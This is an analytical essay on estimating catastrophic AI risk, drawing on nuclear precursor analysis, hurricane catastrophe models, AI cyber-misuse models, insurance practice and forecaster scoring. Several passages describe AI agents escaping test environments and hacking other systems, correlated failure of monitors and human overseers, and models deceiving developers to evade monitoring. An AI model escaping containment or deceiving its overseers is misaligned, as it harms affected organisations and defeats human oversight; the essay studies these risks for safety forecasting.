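The quality of the curve depends on where the probabilities come from. In September 2004, forecasters at one stage gave Hurricane Ivan a 25% chance of staying on course for New Orleans as an extreme storm. It turned away, and Hurricane Katrina flooded the city the next year. That 25% is good evidence because forecasters produced it from weather models before anyone knew the outcome. Woo also discusses a 1994 plot to crash a hijacked plane into the Eiffel Tower, which French commandos stopped after an informant revealed the hijackers' plan. Woo puts the chance that the informant would have failed at 10% or more, which is plausible but only a judgement. Most counterfactual probabilities for AI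 would be closer to this kind of judgement than to the hurricane forecast.

### Four near misses a year

Suppose, for example, that four times a year, an AI agent gets out of a test environment and into another organisation's computer systems. Staff have always cut it off before it did serious damage, but this last safeguard has a 1 in 200 chance of failing each time. We should then expect 4 ÷ 200 = 0.02 serious harms a year, or one every 50 years.

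An analyst estimates severity by looking at what each agent had reached and asking what would have happened if nobody had cut it off. The numbers in this table are also invented.

| System the agent reached | Damage stays at one company ($10 million) | Damage spreads to its customers ($1 billion) | Damage hits shared infrastructure ($50 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small retailer | 95% | 5% | 0% |
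| Law firm | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Software supplier | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| Cloud provider | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Average | 80% | 18% | 2% |

Multiplying the conditional severity in the bottom row by 0.02 gives an annual probability of about 2% for a loss of at least $10 million, 0.4% for at least $1 billion and 0.04% for $50 billion. The expected loss is about $24 million a year, and 84% of that comes from the 2% of harms that hit shared infrastructure.

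If agents escaped eight times a year instead of four, in the same mix of cases, all three probabilities would double but the conditional severity would stay the same. If the 6% for the cloud provider should have been 18%, the expected loss would more than double, and counting escapes would not reveal the mistake. A forecaster who wants to learn about severity should therefore study what the agents could have reached, and spend the most time on the one or two worst cases.

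The assumed failure rate of 1 in 200 is just as hard to check. After ten years and 40 near misses, the forecaster would know to within about 30% how often agents escape. But if the last safeguard had held all 40 times, its failure rate could still be as high as 7% at the 95% confidence level, which is 14 times the assumed value. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 200 would take about 600 near misses without a failure, or 150 years at four a year. Deliberate tests of the safeguard could provide this evidence much faster, provided that they resemble real escapes.

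Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose the 1 in 200 came from multiplying the rates at which a monitoring system misses escapes (1 in 10) and the engineer on duty fails to stop them (1 in 20). This assumes the two failures are independent. If the engineer relies on the system's alerts, and so fails to stop half of the escapes the system misses, the combined failure rate is 1 in 20. We should then expect a serious harm every five years instead of every 50.

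Assuming that barriers fail independently has hidden large risks before. Eight barriers failed before the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010. If each had an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing, all eight would fail together once in 100 million attempts. Lloyd's attributes the failure partly to human errors that made the barriers less independent than they looked.

NRC analysts include some dependence in their models. For Duane Arnold, Hunter assumed that about 13% of strainer blockages in such conditions would affect both strainers, and that operators who failed to connect one type of backup generator would also fail to connect the other. AI safeguards could need larger corrections for dependence. If a developer uses one AI model to monitor another and trained both on similar data, the two models may share blind spots.

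### When a lucky escape feels like success

People often learn the wrong lesson from near misses. In an experiment reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff rated the manager of a space mission. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and others that it had escaped failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both quite differently from the one whose mission failed.

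In later experiments, all participants saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley found that its members felt safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely.

Before foam from a fuel tank fatally damaged the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, foam had come off on more than 80% of the shuttle missions for which NASA had pictures, and the loss of foam was serious on almost 10%. After each safe landing, someone could have estimated how often such a loss would destroy a shuttle. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data suggesting that people who escape flood damage by luck become more likely to let their insurance lapse.

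The way people describe a near miss can reverse its effect on risk-taking. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. If a developer announces that its safeguards "contained" an agent and a critic replies that the agent "nearly" caused a disaster, the first description could make readers less cautious and the second more cautious, even though the facts are the same.

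Forecasters can avoid some of this by estimating separately how often the danger arises and how often the last safeguard fails. Suppose a forecaster thinks escapes are equally likely to average 0.4 or 4 a year, and the last safeguard is equally likely to fail 1 time in 200 or 1 time in 10. The forecaster expects about 0.12 serious harms a year. Then four escapes occur in one year, and the safeguard holds each time.

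The four escapes favour the higher rate by more than 270 to 1, but the four successes favour the better safeguard by only about 3 to 2. The forecast should therefore rise to 0.17 harms a year, even though no harm occurred. If the forecaster had already been sure that escapes averaged four a year, the same evidence should lower the forecast from 0.21 to 0.17. A near miss can therefore be reassuring only to a forecaster who already expected it.

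The finding about feeling safer also applies to people who read forecasts. A forecaster might correctly leave a probability unchanged after a near miss while a government that uses the forecast becomes less careful. Publishing an estimate of the loss if the safeguard had failed would help.

### Near misses on record

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (OECD, 2024) distinguishes AI incidents, which lead to harm such as injury or disruption of critical infrastructure, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses count as hazards. The definition sets no minimum probability for "plausibly", so an event with a 1 in 3 chance of causing a disaster and one with a 1 in 100,000 chance could both qualify. The NRC's threshold of 1 in a million is much more useful to a forecaster, but applying it to AI would require models of how safeguards fail.

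Public databases are a poor source of near misses. The AI Incident Database includes some, but it relies heavily on news reports, and journalists seldom hear about a problem that a company fixed internally. The entries also rarely record which safeguards failed and which worked. Reviewers disagree about the severity of actual harms, so they would probably disagree more about the harm a near miss could have caused.

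Reporting laws mostly cover harm that has already happened. California requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve death, injury or other actual harm. The fourth, which is closer to a near miss, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. Because this category requires deception, an agent that broke out of a test without deceiving anyone might not count.

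The EU's AI Act likewise defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm. Its code of practice for general-purpose models goes further by setting a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies itself out of its developer's systems.

The most relevant events so far came to light in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the European Commission plans to formally investigate both companies. "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (The Next Web, October 2026) says that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing.

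Breaking into someone else's system is arguably already a harm, so these events are near misses only relative to a larger harm, such as an attack that disables a hospital network. They are good evidence that one safeguard, the barrier around a test environment, can fail. To estimate the chance of a larger harm, a forecaster would need to know what stopped each agent. If an agent stopped because it had finished its task, that is much weaker evidence of safety than if it tried to continue and a second barrier blocked it.

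### What companies choose to disclose

The nuclear programme works partly because plants can't easily hide events. Sattison calls compliance with the reporting law "virtually absolute" because the NRC has permanent inspectors at every plant and penalties are severe. Sattison also says any precursor programme has to deal with barriers to honest disclosure, such as fear of repercussions and commercial secrecy.

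AI developers have more freedom to decide which near misses to publish. If they disclose half, the true rate is twice the published one, and anyone who knows the fraction can easily correct for it. Correcting for which half they choose is harder. Developers might prefer to publish cases that a safeguard stopped quickly, which would make safeguards look more reliable and the possible damage look smaller. If only dramatic cases leak, the possible damage would look larger than it is.

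A developer that reports four near misses might be safer than one that reports none, because it might be looking harder for them. Forecasters who count every disclosure against the company that made it give companies a reason to stop disclosing.

Even if developers disclosed every near miss, estimating how often they happen would also require a count of the opportunities for them. The NRC uses years of reactor operation as its denominator. For AI agents, it might be test runs or hours of operation, broken down by how much access the agents had. Four escapes in 10,000 runs would be alarming, but four in 10 million might not be. Without that count, a rise from four escapes to eight could mean that agents have become more dangerous, or only that the developer ran twice as many tests.

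## Building and checking catastrophe models

Insurers sell cover against losses they have rarely or never seen, such as those from a very strong hurricane hitting the centre of Miami. Near misses show how past events could have been worse, but insurers also have to consider storms unlike any on record. They do this with a catastrophe model, which produces an exceedance curve by simulating possible events, what is exposed to them and how much damage follows.

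### From wind speed to dollars

A hurricane model begins with an event catalogue, a long list of artificial storms, each with an annual probability. Modellers fit distributions to the tracks, sizes and strengths of past hurricanes and draw new combinations from those distributions. For each storm, they calculate the wind speed at every insured address.

Exposure data describe where the insured buildings are, what they are made of and what they would cost to replace. A vulnerability function then gives the share of a building's value that a given wind speed destroys. Finally, the modeller applies the financial terms of each policy, such as the deductible, which is the part of the loss that the owner pays.

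Suppose an insurer covers coastal houses worth $2 billion and inland houses worth $3 billion, and every policy has a deductible of 2% of the house's value. If a strong hurricane destroys 32% of the value of each coastal house and 12% of each inland house, the insurer pays 30% and 10% after the deductible, which is $600 million plus $300 million, or $900 million. This table shows the same calculation for four invented storms.

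| Hurricane | Annual probability | Damage on the coast | Damage inland | Insured loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 3% | 1% | $20 million | $2.0 million |
| Moderate | 4% | 12% | 4% | $260 million | $10.4 million |
| Strong | 1% | 32% | 12% | $900 million | $9.0 million |
| Extreme | 0.2% | 62% | 32% | $2,100 million | $4.2 million |

The last column adds up to $25.6 million, the average annual loss. The insurer has to collect at least this much each year, before expenses and profit.

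The 1-in-100-year loss is the loss at which the exceedance curve passes 1%. A loss of $2.1 billion has a 0.2% chance each year. If the storms occur independently, a loss of at least $900 million has a chance of 1 − (0.998 × 0.99), or about 1.2%, so the 1-in-100-year loss is $900 million. Insurers often call this a "probable maximum loss", although larger losses are possible. If the extreme hurricane cost $4.2 billion instead of $2.1 billion, the 1-in-100-year loss would still be $900 million, so estimating how bad the worst storms could be requires the rest of the curve.

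The example assumes that all houses in an area suffer equal damage, but real models need to include how damage varies between houses. If every house loses 2% of its value, the insurer pays nothing. If half the houses lose 4% and the rest lose nothing, the average damage is the same, but the insurer pays 1% of the total value.

A real catalogue contains far more storms, and several can strike in one year. If the modeller simulates 10,000 years and sorts them by loss, the 100th largest is roughly the 1-in-100-year loss. Simulating more years reduces sampling error, but it can't correct errors in the catalogue. If the assumed rate of extreme hurricanes is half the true rate, even a million simulated years will contain only about half as many extreme hurricanes as they should.

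### What Hurricane Andrew exposed

Before 1992, insurers estimated their possible losses with rules of thumb based on premiums, according to Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022). They typically sent no exposure data to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, according to Claims Journal's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017). Hurricane Hugo had cost insurers $4 billion in 1989, and a belief had spread that no hurricane could cost them more than $7 billion, according to Insurance & Technology.

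Hurricane Andrew struck just south of Miami on August 24, 1992, and cost insurers $15.5 billion. Eleven of them became insolvent.

The assumed maximum was less than half the actual loss because insurers had relied on past losses without considering how many more buildings a similar storm could hit. Karen Clark, who had founded the modelling company AIR, explained this three months later in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (Clark, 1992). She pointed out that the two hurricanes had nearly identical maximum winds, but that the Miami area had almost four times as many people as Charleston, the main city near Hugo's landfall. Multiplying Hugo's $4 billion by four would have given $16 billion. This is close to the actual loss partly by luck, because the storms also differed in size and the houses in value. But even this crude correction for exposure would have been much better than the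 $7 billion limit.

Florida had also gone 17 years without a major hurricane while its coastal population grew rapidly. The potential loss kept rising, but insurers could easily take the quiet years as reassurance.

AIR's model did much better. Churney and Ma, writing for AIR, report that within hours of landfall the company estimated that losses could reach $13 billion. One client bet Clark £5 that losses wouldn't exceed $6 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *'The Phones Started Ringing Right Away'* (2022). The final loss was 19% above AIR's upper figure, and one storm is weak evidence that a model is right. But AIR published its estimate before anyone knew the outcome, which is more convincing than reproducing a loss the model's builders have already seen.

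Insurers then adopted catastrophe models widely. Verisk's *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe* credits modelling for the fact that disasters in 2011 cost insurers $110 billion without bankrupting any of them. This is weak evidence for the models, because Verisk owns AIR and sells them, and because the losses were spread over several countries. Relying on models also has risks. PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016) warned that a storm like Andrew hitting Miami directly would probably cost over $200 billion, more than many companies' probable maximum losses.

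### Testing the parts separately

Losses expected once in 100 years are too rare for modellers to check their estimates directly, so they test each part of the model against data for that part. Florida requires this by law. In 1995 its legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to review the hurricane models that insurers use to justify home insurance prices. The commission's current standards, published in its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025), cover meteorology, statistics, vulnerability, actuarial methods, computing and general matters such as the modellers' qualifications.

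Modellers compare their catalogue with a 125-year record that includes 75 hurricane landfalls in Florida. They also compare simulated winds with measurements from particular hurricanes, and simulated damage with insurance claims. The landfall record is a weak test of how often the strongest hurricanes occur. Only three of the 75 were Category 5, the highest category, so the 95% interval for the true rate of Category 5 landfalls runs from about one in 200 years to one in 14. One of the three, Andrew, was classified as Category 4 until meteorologists upgraded it ten years later. A single hurricane can produce thousands of claims, so modellers know much more about what a given wind does to a house than about how often the strongest winds occur.

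Testing the parts also reveals errors that cancel out in the total. Suppose the modeller of the four invented storms doubled every probability and halved every loss. The average annual loss would still be $25.6 million, but the 1-in-100-year loss would fall from $900 million to $450 million. Checking the average would miss the mistake, but counting storms would reveal it. The commission therefore requires the meteorological, vulnerability and actuarial parts to each be sound on their own, and rejects unjustified adjustments that make the model match a specific past hurricane.

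A catastrophe model can be accurate about everything it includes and still leave out a major source of loss. The commission requires modellers to include demand surge, the rise in repair costs when a disaster creates a shortage of builders and materials. But its hurricane standards exclude flooding, including flooding from seawater that a storm pushes ashore, because separate standards cover it. A hurricane model could therefore be right about wind damage and still give a figure far below the total cost of a storm.

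### Past storms, rival models and outside reviewers

Modellers also back-test the whole chain by running the model on past events and comparing the results with actual losses. Florida requires the results to be unbiased across several insurers' claims, including those from Hurricanes Irma, Michael and Ian. It also requires modellers to rerun hurricanes since 1901 over today's houses, which corrects the mistake insurers made after Hugo.

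A back-test is weaker evidence than a forecast because the modellers already know the outcomes and may have adjusted the model to fit them. They can reduce this problem by leaving some storms out when building the model. But there are so few extreme hurricanes that leaving one out removes much of the evidence about the tail.

The commission has outside experts inspect each model. Its *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Verisk's model records a four-day visit in March 2025. The reviewers can examine trade secrets in private, and the commission votes on the standards in public. This gives a company less reason to hide how its model works. But the process depends on having enough qualified people, and in November 2025, five of the commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology and statistics, though its visiting team had included specialists in both.

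Florida also has its own public model, developed at Florida International University. Under *Fla. Stat. 627.06281*, it has to pass the same review as the commercial models. All modellers estimate losses for the same set of insured houses, at frequencies from once in 5 years to once in 10,000 years, so readers can compare the estimates line by line. A large difference shows that at least one model is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because the modellers use much of the same storm record and scientific literature and may share the same mistake. The 125 years of history are also too short to test an estimate of a 1-in-10,000-year loss.

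### Cyberattacks broken into steps

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has built the closest equivalent for AI harms. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of attack, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they calculate

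expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The severity is the damage per successful attack, and the other three factors multiplied together give the number of successful attacks a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by 50%, the expected loss would be about five times as large.

Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by breaking it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics such as getting into a network and moving between its computers. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so the estimate is the product of the chances of success at each step, given success at the step before. A five-step attack with a 60% chance of success at each step works 8% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 70%, the attack works 17% of the time.

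The modellers first used police data, security companies' reports and case studies to estimate every factor for a baseline world in which AI gives attackers little or no help. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. The data are poor because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep attacks quiet.

Murray and colleagues then estimate the effect of AI by linking each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. They use Cybench, which contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. For a given task, experts estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve it. This allows forecasts for AI systems that don't exist yet, but it relies on the experts' judgement about how an AI's test score relates to its effect on crime. Neither benchmark tests the ability to trick people, which is central to some of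 the attacks.

### Nine experts and five personas

Murray and colleagues collected the estimates with the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Each expert privately gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons in a workshop and privately make final estimates. Stating the range before the confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence.

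Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. That scenario alone required about 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues instructed the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different invented experts.

In a test on the ransomware scenario, the language model's estimates of the chance that a step succeeds were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The experts estimated much larger increases in total loss, sometimes more than ten times the model's. No outcomes exist to score either set of estimates, so the comparison doesn't show which is more accurate.

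The language model also sometimes gave illogical answers, estimating a lower loss when the AI could solve a harder task, even though Murray and colleagues had specified that the AI could solve all the easier tasks too. People also made mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently having ignored it.

The simulation combines the estimates by repeatedly picking one expert at random and drawing every factor from that expert's ranges. If an expert expects both more attackers and more damage, those estimates stay together. Averaging each factor across experts first would lose this link and make very high losses look less likely.

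With the best AI available in late 2025, expected losses exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the largest increase was for fraudulent emails sent by amateurs. An AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks would increase losses further. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across all the scenarios. Murray and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and advise against using them directly for decisions. AI has also advanced a lot since they ran the simulations.

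In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, expected losses fell. One explanation is that an unreliable AI tool might slow down skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from the language model giving narrower ranges than the baseline did. The simulation calculates the mean of a quantity as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose the baseline damage runs from zero to $20 million, with $1 million most likely and a mean of $4 million. If the language model keeps $1 million as the most likely value but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $2 million, the mean falls to about $1.1 million. AI would appear to cut the damage by almost three-quarters, only because the estimate no longer included the worst cases.

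### An uncertain average is not a bad year

The final distribution shows how uncertain the experts are about the average annual loss, but not how much losses vary from year to year. The hurricane insurer might know for certain that its average annual loss is $25.6 million and still have a 1.2% chance of losing at least $900 million next year. Someone who reads the distribution as an exceedance curve would mistake a 5% chance that the average exceeds $1 billion for a 5% chance of a year with losses above $1 billion, and would probably underestimate the chance of a very bad year.

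Murray and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect damage per attack to have a heavy tail, doubt that experts can allow for it intuitively, and suggest modelling the tail separately.

Suppose there are 100 successful attacks a year, costing $1 million each on average, so the expected annual loss is $100 million. If damage per attack never exceeds $5 million, no attack can cost $100 million. If damage per attack follows a Pareto distribution with the same average and an exponent of 1.5, there is a 2% chance each year that at least one attack costs more than $100 million. A modeller could estimate the exponent by fitting a tail to past claims, but the estimate would be uncertain because there are few claims to fit.

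The models also treat each attack as having one target, so they largely exclude cases where a single piece of malicious software spreads through thousands of companies, which are the events insurers worry about most. Murray and colleagues measure only economic harm and do not model entirely new kinds of attack.

### Attackers move to the next house

Strengthening half the roofs in Florida won't change the next hurricane's path, but attackers may respond to a new defence by choosing different targets. Suppose half of a country's hospitals buy a defence that stops every ransomware attack. If attackers keep choosing hospitals at random, half as many attacks succeed. If they can tell which hospitals have the defence, they will attack the others, and the number of successful attacks may not fall at all. Murray and colleagues don't model how defenders might respond to AI, and they warn that cybercrime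 changes quickly. For example, the Clop ransomware group used to encrypt victims' files as well as stealing them, but now increasingly just steals them.

Hurricane damage also has physical limits, because the ocean's heat limits a storm's strength and a storm can only damage what is in its path. The insurer with $5 billion of houses can't lose more than $5 billion on them. But a software flaw can affect every user in the world at once, and a harm that spreads from computers to power grids and hospitals has no obvious maximum short of the whole population. There is also no record of catastrophic AI harms to compare with the record of Florida's 75 hurricanes.

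Terrorism is an intermediate case. Terrorists choose their targets and adapt, so past attacks are a poor guide to how often new ones will happen. But once a modeller assumes a particular bomb at a particular address, the damage depends on physics and on who is nearby. In the Atlanta car-bomb scenario, for example, conditional severity is easier to estimate than likelihood because engineers can test blast damage without waiting for an attack. Forecasters could use the same method for some AI harms, such as the release of a toxic gas, which spreads through a city in the same way whether or not a chatbot helped to make it.

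Cyber models are even closer to what AI forecasters need. Their exposure data show which companies depend on which software, and new claims arrive every year. But Henderson and colleagues had only four catastrophes in their claims data, so cyber modellers still have to extrapolate to the largest attacks.

Testing a model's parts separately also works well for AI. A researcher can measure how often employees click on fraudulent emails written by AI without waiting for a large theft. Murray and colleagues note that such experiments are expensive and sometimes impossible, since nobody can run a realistic trial of state espionage. The experiments also can't measure future AI systems. The rule against errors that cancel out is useful too, because a model that assumes too many attackers and too little damage per attack could still match the known total of cybercrime losses.

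Rival groups could also publish estimates for the same attacks, victims and loss sizes, as Florida requires. Murray, Barrett and colleagues suggest a simple test of the whole model. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and actual losses don't rise, someone should review it. The FBI's annual totals could reveal a change that large, although better defences might also be why losses didn't rise. This would test the model's forecast of ordinary losses much sooner than its forecast of a catastrophe.

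### How insurers treat AI losses in 2026

Many insurers don't know how much AI risk they already cover. Some policies neither include nor exclude it, which is known as "silent" cover. A report by AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents, found silent cover concentrated in policies for cyberattacks, general liability, company directors and technology errors, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Insurers might have to pay for AI losses that they never included in their prices.

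The same thing happened with cyberattacks. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* describes how insurers could have to pay for cyberattacks under policies never designed to cover them. In 2019, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told insurers to state clearly whether their policies covered cyber risks, and changing the policies took several years.

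Many American insurers are now considering excluding AI. ISO, a part of Verisk that writes standard policy wording, has introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. In July, it was too early to know how many would do so. According to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, the insurer Berkley has gone further and added "absolute" exclusions to some policies for any claim involving the use of AI.

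The wording could lead to disputes. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", gives ISO's definition of generative AI, which covers systems trained on data that can create content or responses, including code. An AI agent that writes malicious software would probably count, but a driverless car's vision system might not. The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, so insurers and their customers may also argue about how much the AI has to contribute to the harm. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

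Other insurers are adding explicit cover. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are doing this while American ones concentrate on exclusions. The British insurer CFC, for example, is adding AI wording to its cyber and professional liability policies.

The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for the insurance industry, found that generative AI is hard to insure mainly because both the maximum possible loss and the average loss are large, and because customers know more about their own risk than insurers do. Companies that use AI heavily or have already had serious incidents tend to be more eager to buy insurance. Their claims could therefore make AI look more dangerous than it is for the average company.

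Losses could also come at once. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, warns that many of an insurer's customers may depend on the same underlying AI model. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1% annual chance of losing $1 million in an AI failure. The average annual loss is $10 million. If the failures are independent, the 1-in-100-year loss is about $18 million. If all the customers use the same model and it can only fail for everyone at once, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion.

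An exclusion is therefore weak evidence that an insurer expects catastrophic AI losses, because it may only mean that the insurer can't tell these two situations apart. Widespread exclusions would also make this problem harder to solve, because insurers will collect far less data on AI losses that their policies don't cover. They learned how wind damages houses by recording the claims they paid.

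## Scoring forecasters against one another

Where insurers have no claims to learn from, modellers have to rely on people's judgement, and nobody can pay those people for accuracy by checking their forecasts against outcomes, as is usual. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks an expert how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. A bankrupt firm can't pay, so an expert who expects payment after the quarter does best by answering zero. People who forecast human extinction have the same incentive. An organiser can avoid this problem by scoring forecasters now, against other forecasters' answers.

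### Predicting the other team

The best-tested method for catastrophe forecasts is reciprocal scoring. Karger and colleagues recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to try to be accurate, their best strategy is to try to be accurate too.

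Karger and colleagues give a small example of what could go wrong. Anna, Bob and Charlie each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three answers match, and nothing otherwise. It is an equilibrium for all three to say 500 million, because nobody can gain by changing their answer alone, but for the same reason it is also an equilibrium for all three to say 100 million or 0.

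The lazy equilibria disappear under a few assumptions. Anna always does the serious modelling because the prize is large enough to justify it. Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the tournament does the modelling, though they needn't know who. Everyone also believes that people who do the modelling will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by forecasting 500 million.

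One diligent forecaster is enough here only because all three answers must match. Karger and colleagues instead recommend paying forecasters for closeness to the other team's median, and one person can't move a median much. If one member of a team of 12 says 500 million and the other 11 say 0, the median is 0, so the other team does best by saying 0 too. More than half of each team would have to be diligent. That seems plausible for proven forecasters who care about their reputations, but it is a stronger assumption than the example needs. Even if the assumptions hold, 500 million is only the answer that careful people would reach, and it could still be wrong.

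### A test on ten short questions

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with known outcomes. After exclusions, their sample was 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities for June 30, such as the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. For each quantity, they gave five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to three groups. They told one group that the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes would each win $100, and another that the prizes would go to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, five people won $100 by lottery. Another 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

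In this table, lower scores are better, and the control group's errors have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Group | People | Median score, best guess | Median score, all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
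| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The group scored against superforecasters did about as well on best guesses as the group scored against outcomes (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. The group scored against outcomes did somewhat better on all five percentiles (p = 0.03).

Lehmann points out that this wasn't quite a test of reciprocal scoring, because ordinary people were predicting the answers of a panel they had good reason to think was more skilled, and nobody on the panel was trying to predict theirs. Two equally skilled groups might behave differently.

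The study also can't show whether the method produces good forecasts of extremes. Karger and colleagues scored the five percentiles by squaring the distance between each one and the outcome. In their example, someone who forecasts 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees gets a penalty of 1,125 when the temperature turns out to be 75. Someone who put all five percentiles very close to 80 would get a penalty of only about 125, despite claiming to be almost certain of a wrong answer. This measure rewards narrow ranges, even though a severity forecast with a heavy tail needs a wide one.

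### Thirteen pandemic policies

In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring on questions that nobody could settle. The final sample had 22 experienced forecasters, split into two teams. They predicted US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, then predicted deaths if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or two bundles of policies, with everything else unchanged. The tournament lasted two weeks, and forecasters worked alone for the first four days.

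The table gives the median predicted reduction in 2020 deaths for six of the 13. The last column compares forecasts of a very bad year, one with a death toll at the 95th percentile.

| Policy | Fewer deaths, median forecast | Fewer deaths, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Mask mandate, free masks and three-week stay-at-home order | 48,000 | 123,657 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 | 75,750 |
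| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 | 72,000 |
| Mask mandate | 20,750 | 73,250 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 | 14,700 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 | 0 |

The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Agreement was weaker away from the middle of the distribution, with correlations of 0.60 for the 25th percentile and 0.74 for the 75th. Later research supported some of the ranking, including the low rankings of contact tracing and a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. Several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, though Karger and colleagues note that their version was stricter than most real ones.

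Only the forecasts that assumed no new policy could be resolved. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, and the median 95th percentile was 300,000, so the typical forecaster gave a higher toll only a 5% chance. By September 29, 2021, about 317,000 people had already died that year.

Two teams in the tournament agreed closely on which policies would save the most lives, but both badly underestimated how severe the pandemic would be. Reciprocal scoring couldn't penalise an error that both teams made. This one error doesn't discredit the method, because forecasters paid for accuracy might have made the same mistake, and the tournament had no such group for comparison.

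### Answers that are more common than expected

Drazen Prelec proposed a different method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. A person scores higher if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted, and if their predicted shares are accurate.

The reward for an answer is

ln(actual share who gave it ÷ average predicted share),

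where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose many experts say whether they think the worst AI-enabled attack of the next decade will kill more than 10,000 people. They all start with the same beliefs. They think there is an even chance that such attacks are either very dangerous, in which case 60% of experts will have seen evidence of it, or less dangerous, in which case only 20% will have.

Experts who have seen the evidence give a 75% chance that attacks are very dangerous, so they expect 50% of the group to say yes. Experts who haven't seen it expect 33%. If attacks are very dangerous and everyone answers honestly, 60% say yes, which is more than either kind of expert predicted. The table shows the rewards.

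| | 60% say yes | 20% say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for "yes" | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Reward for "no" | −0.34 | 0.24 |

The expert who has seen the evidence expects to score 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59 ≈ 0.11 for saying yes and about −0.19 for saying no. An expert who hasn't seen it expects to score about −0.28 for saying yes and about 0.05 for saying no. Both expect to score highest by answering honestly, even though nobody ever learns how many people the attack kills.

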